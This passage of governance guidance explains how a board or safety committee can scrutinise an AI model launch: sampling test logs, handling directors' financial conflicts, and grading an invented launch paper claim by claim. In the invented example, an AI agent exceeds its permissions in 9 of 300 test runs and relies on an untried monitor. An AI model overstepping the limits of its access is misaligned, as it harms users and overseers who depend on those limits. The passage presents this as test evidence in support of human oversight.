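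Almost everything a board knows about a model comes from management. Directors can't check all of it, but they can check a sample. Suppose a launch paper relies on 400 test results, and a director picks 20 at random and asks an engineer for the original log of each. If 10% of the results are wrong, the director has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). The director should choose the sample, because management would naturally choose results it has already checked.

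Some directors also have money at stake. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A director with shares or options might gain from a successful launch within weeks, while any harm might take years to appear. Before the vote, each director should disclose any financial interest, including ties to investors, suppliers or large customers. The board can then leave the decision to directors without one, or at least record those directors' votes separately.

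A director can also have a selfish reason to refuse, because people may blame a director for approving a dangerous model but rarely notice the benefits of one that was never released. OpenAI expected Astra to help defenders find and fix security flaws, and a refusal would have delayed that help too. The board should record what it expects customers to lose from a delay, as well as the risks of a launch.

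### A launch paper with grades

In this invented example, a company wants to release a model on June 16. The model can answer questions in a chat window, or work as an agent that handles email, files and payments. Management's covering paper recommends releasing it for both uses on the same day. The safety committee meets on June 10 and grades the six claims separately for each use.

The committee calls a claim supported if evidence about the release candidate backs it up and meets any limit set in advance. A claim is unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or concerns something else. It is untested if nobody has looked for evidence.

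| Claim | Evidence | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team tested the right things | Tests cover every risk area in chat, but nobody tested the payment tools | Supported | Untested |
| It resolved the serious findings | A known jailbreak failed in all 300 retests; the agent exceeded its permissions in 9 of 300 runs, against a limit of 1 | Supported | Unsupported |
| The safety argument is complete | An outside reviewer could not refute the chat argument; the agent argument assumes that an untried monitor works | Supported | Untested |
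| Testing had enough time | Staff fixed and retested the chat problems by May 29; they had no time for a second round of agent fixes | Supported | Unsupported |
| The required people approved | The head of security approved an earlier version | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The written record is accurate | Nobody has compared the draft model card with the results | Untested | Untested |

The committee shouldn't add up the grades, because a well-written model card can't make up for an agent that ignores its permissions. For each gap, it should ask whether someone can supply the missing evidence by a set date, and whether a narrower release would remove the danger.

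The committee refuses to approve the agent. Its failure rate is 3%, and the limit was meant to keep the rate below 2%. Nobody can promise that a fix will work by June 16. The committee tells management that it may propose the agent again once the agent has failed no more than once in 300 runs, on scenarios the engineers haven't seen, and the payment tools and the monitor have been tested.

Chat has two gaps that staff can close within days, so the committee approves a chat-only release on two conditions. By 5 p.m. on June 15, the head of security must approve the release candidate, identified by its hash, and someone outside the launch team must confirm that the draft card matches the results. If either condition is unmet, the approval lapses and the chair tells the launch team to stop. The head of security may refuse, and the committee should treat a refusal as a new finding rather than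 a paperwork delay.

The limited release works only if the company can enforce it. Outside developers who use a chat model through a programming interface can connect it to their own email and payment tools, which turns it back into an agent. The committee therefore restricts the release to the company's own app, with the tools switched off. If management replies that large customers already have contracts for access through the interface from June 16, and that it can't delay this access, the committee has to refuse the chat release as well.
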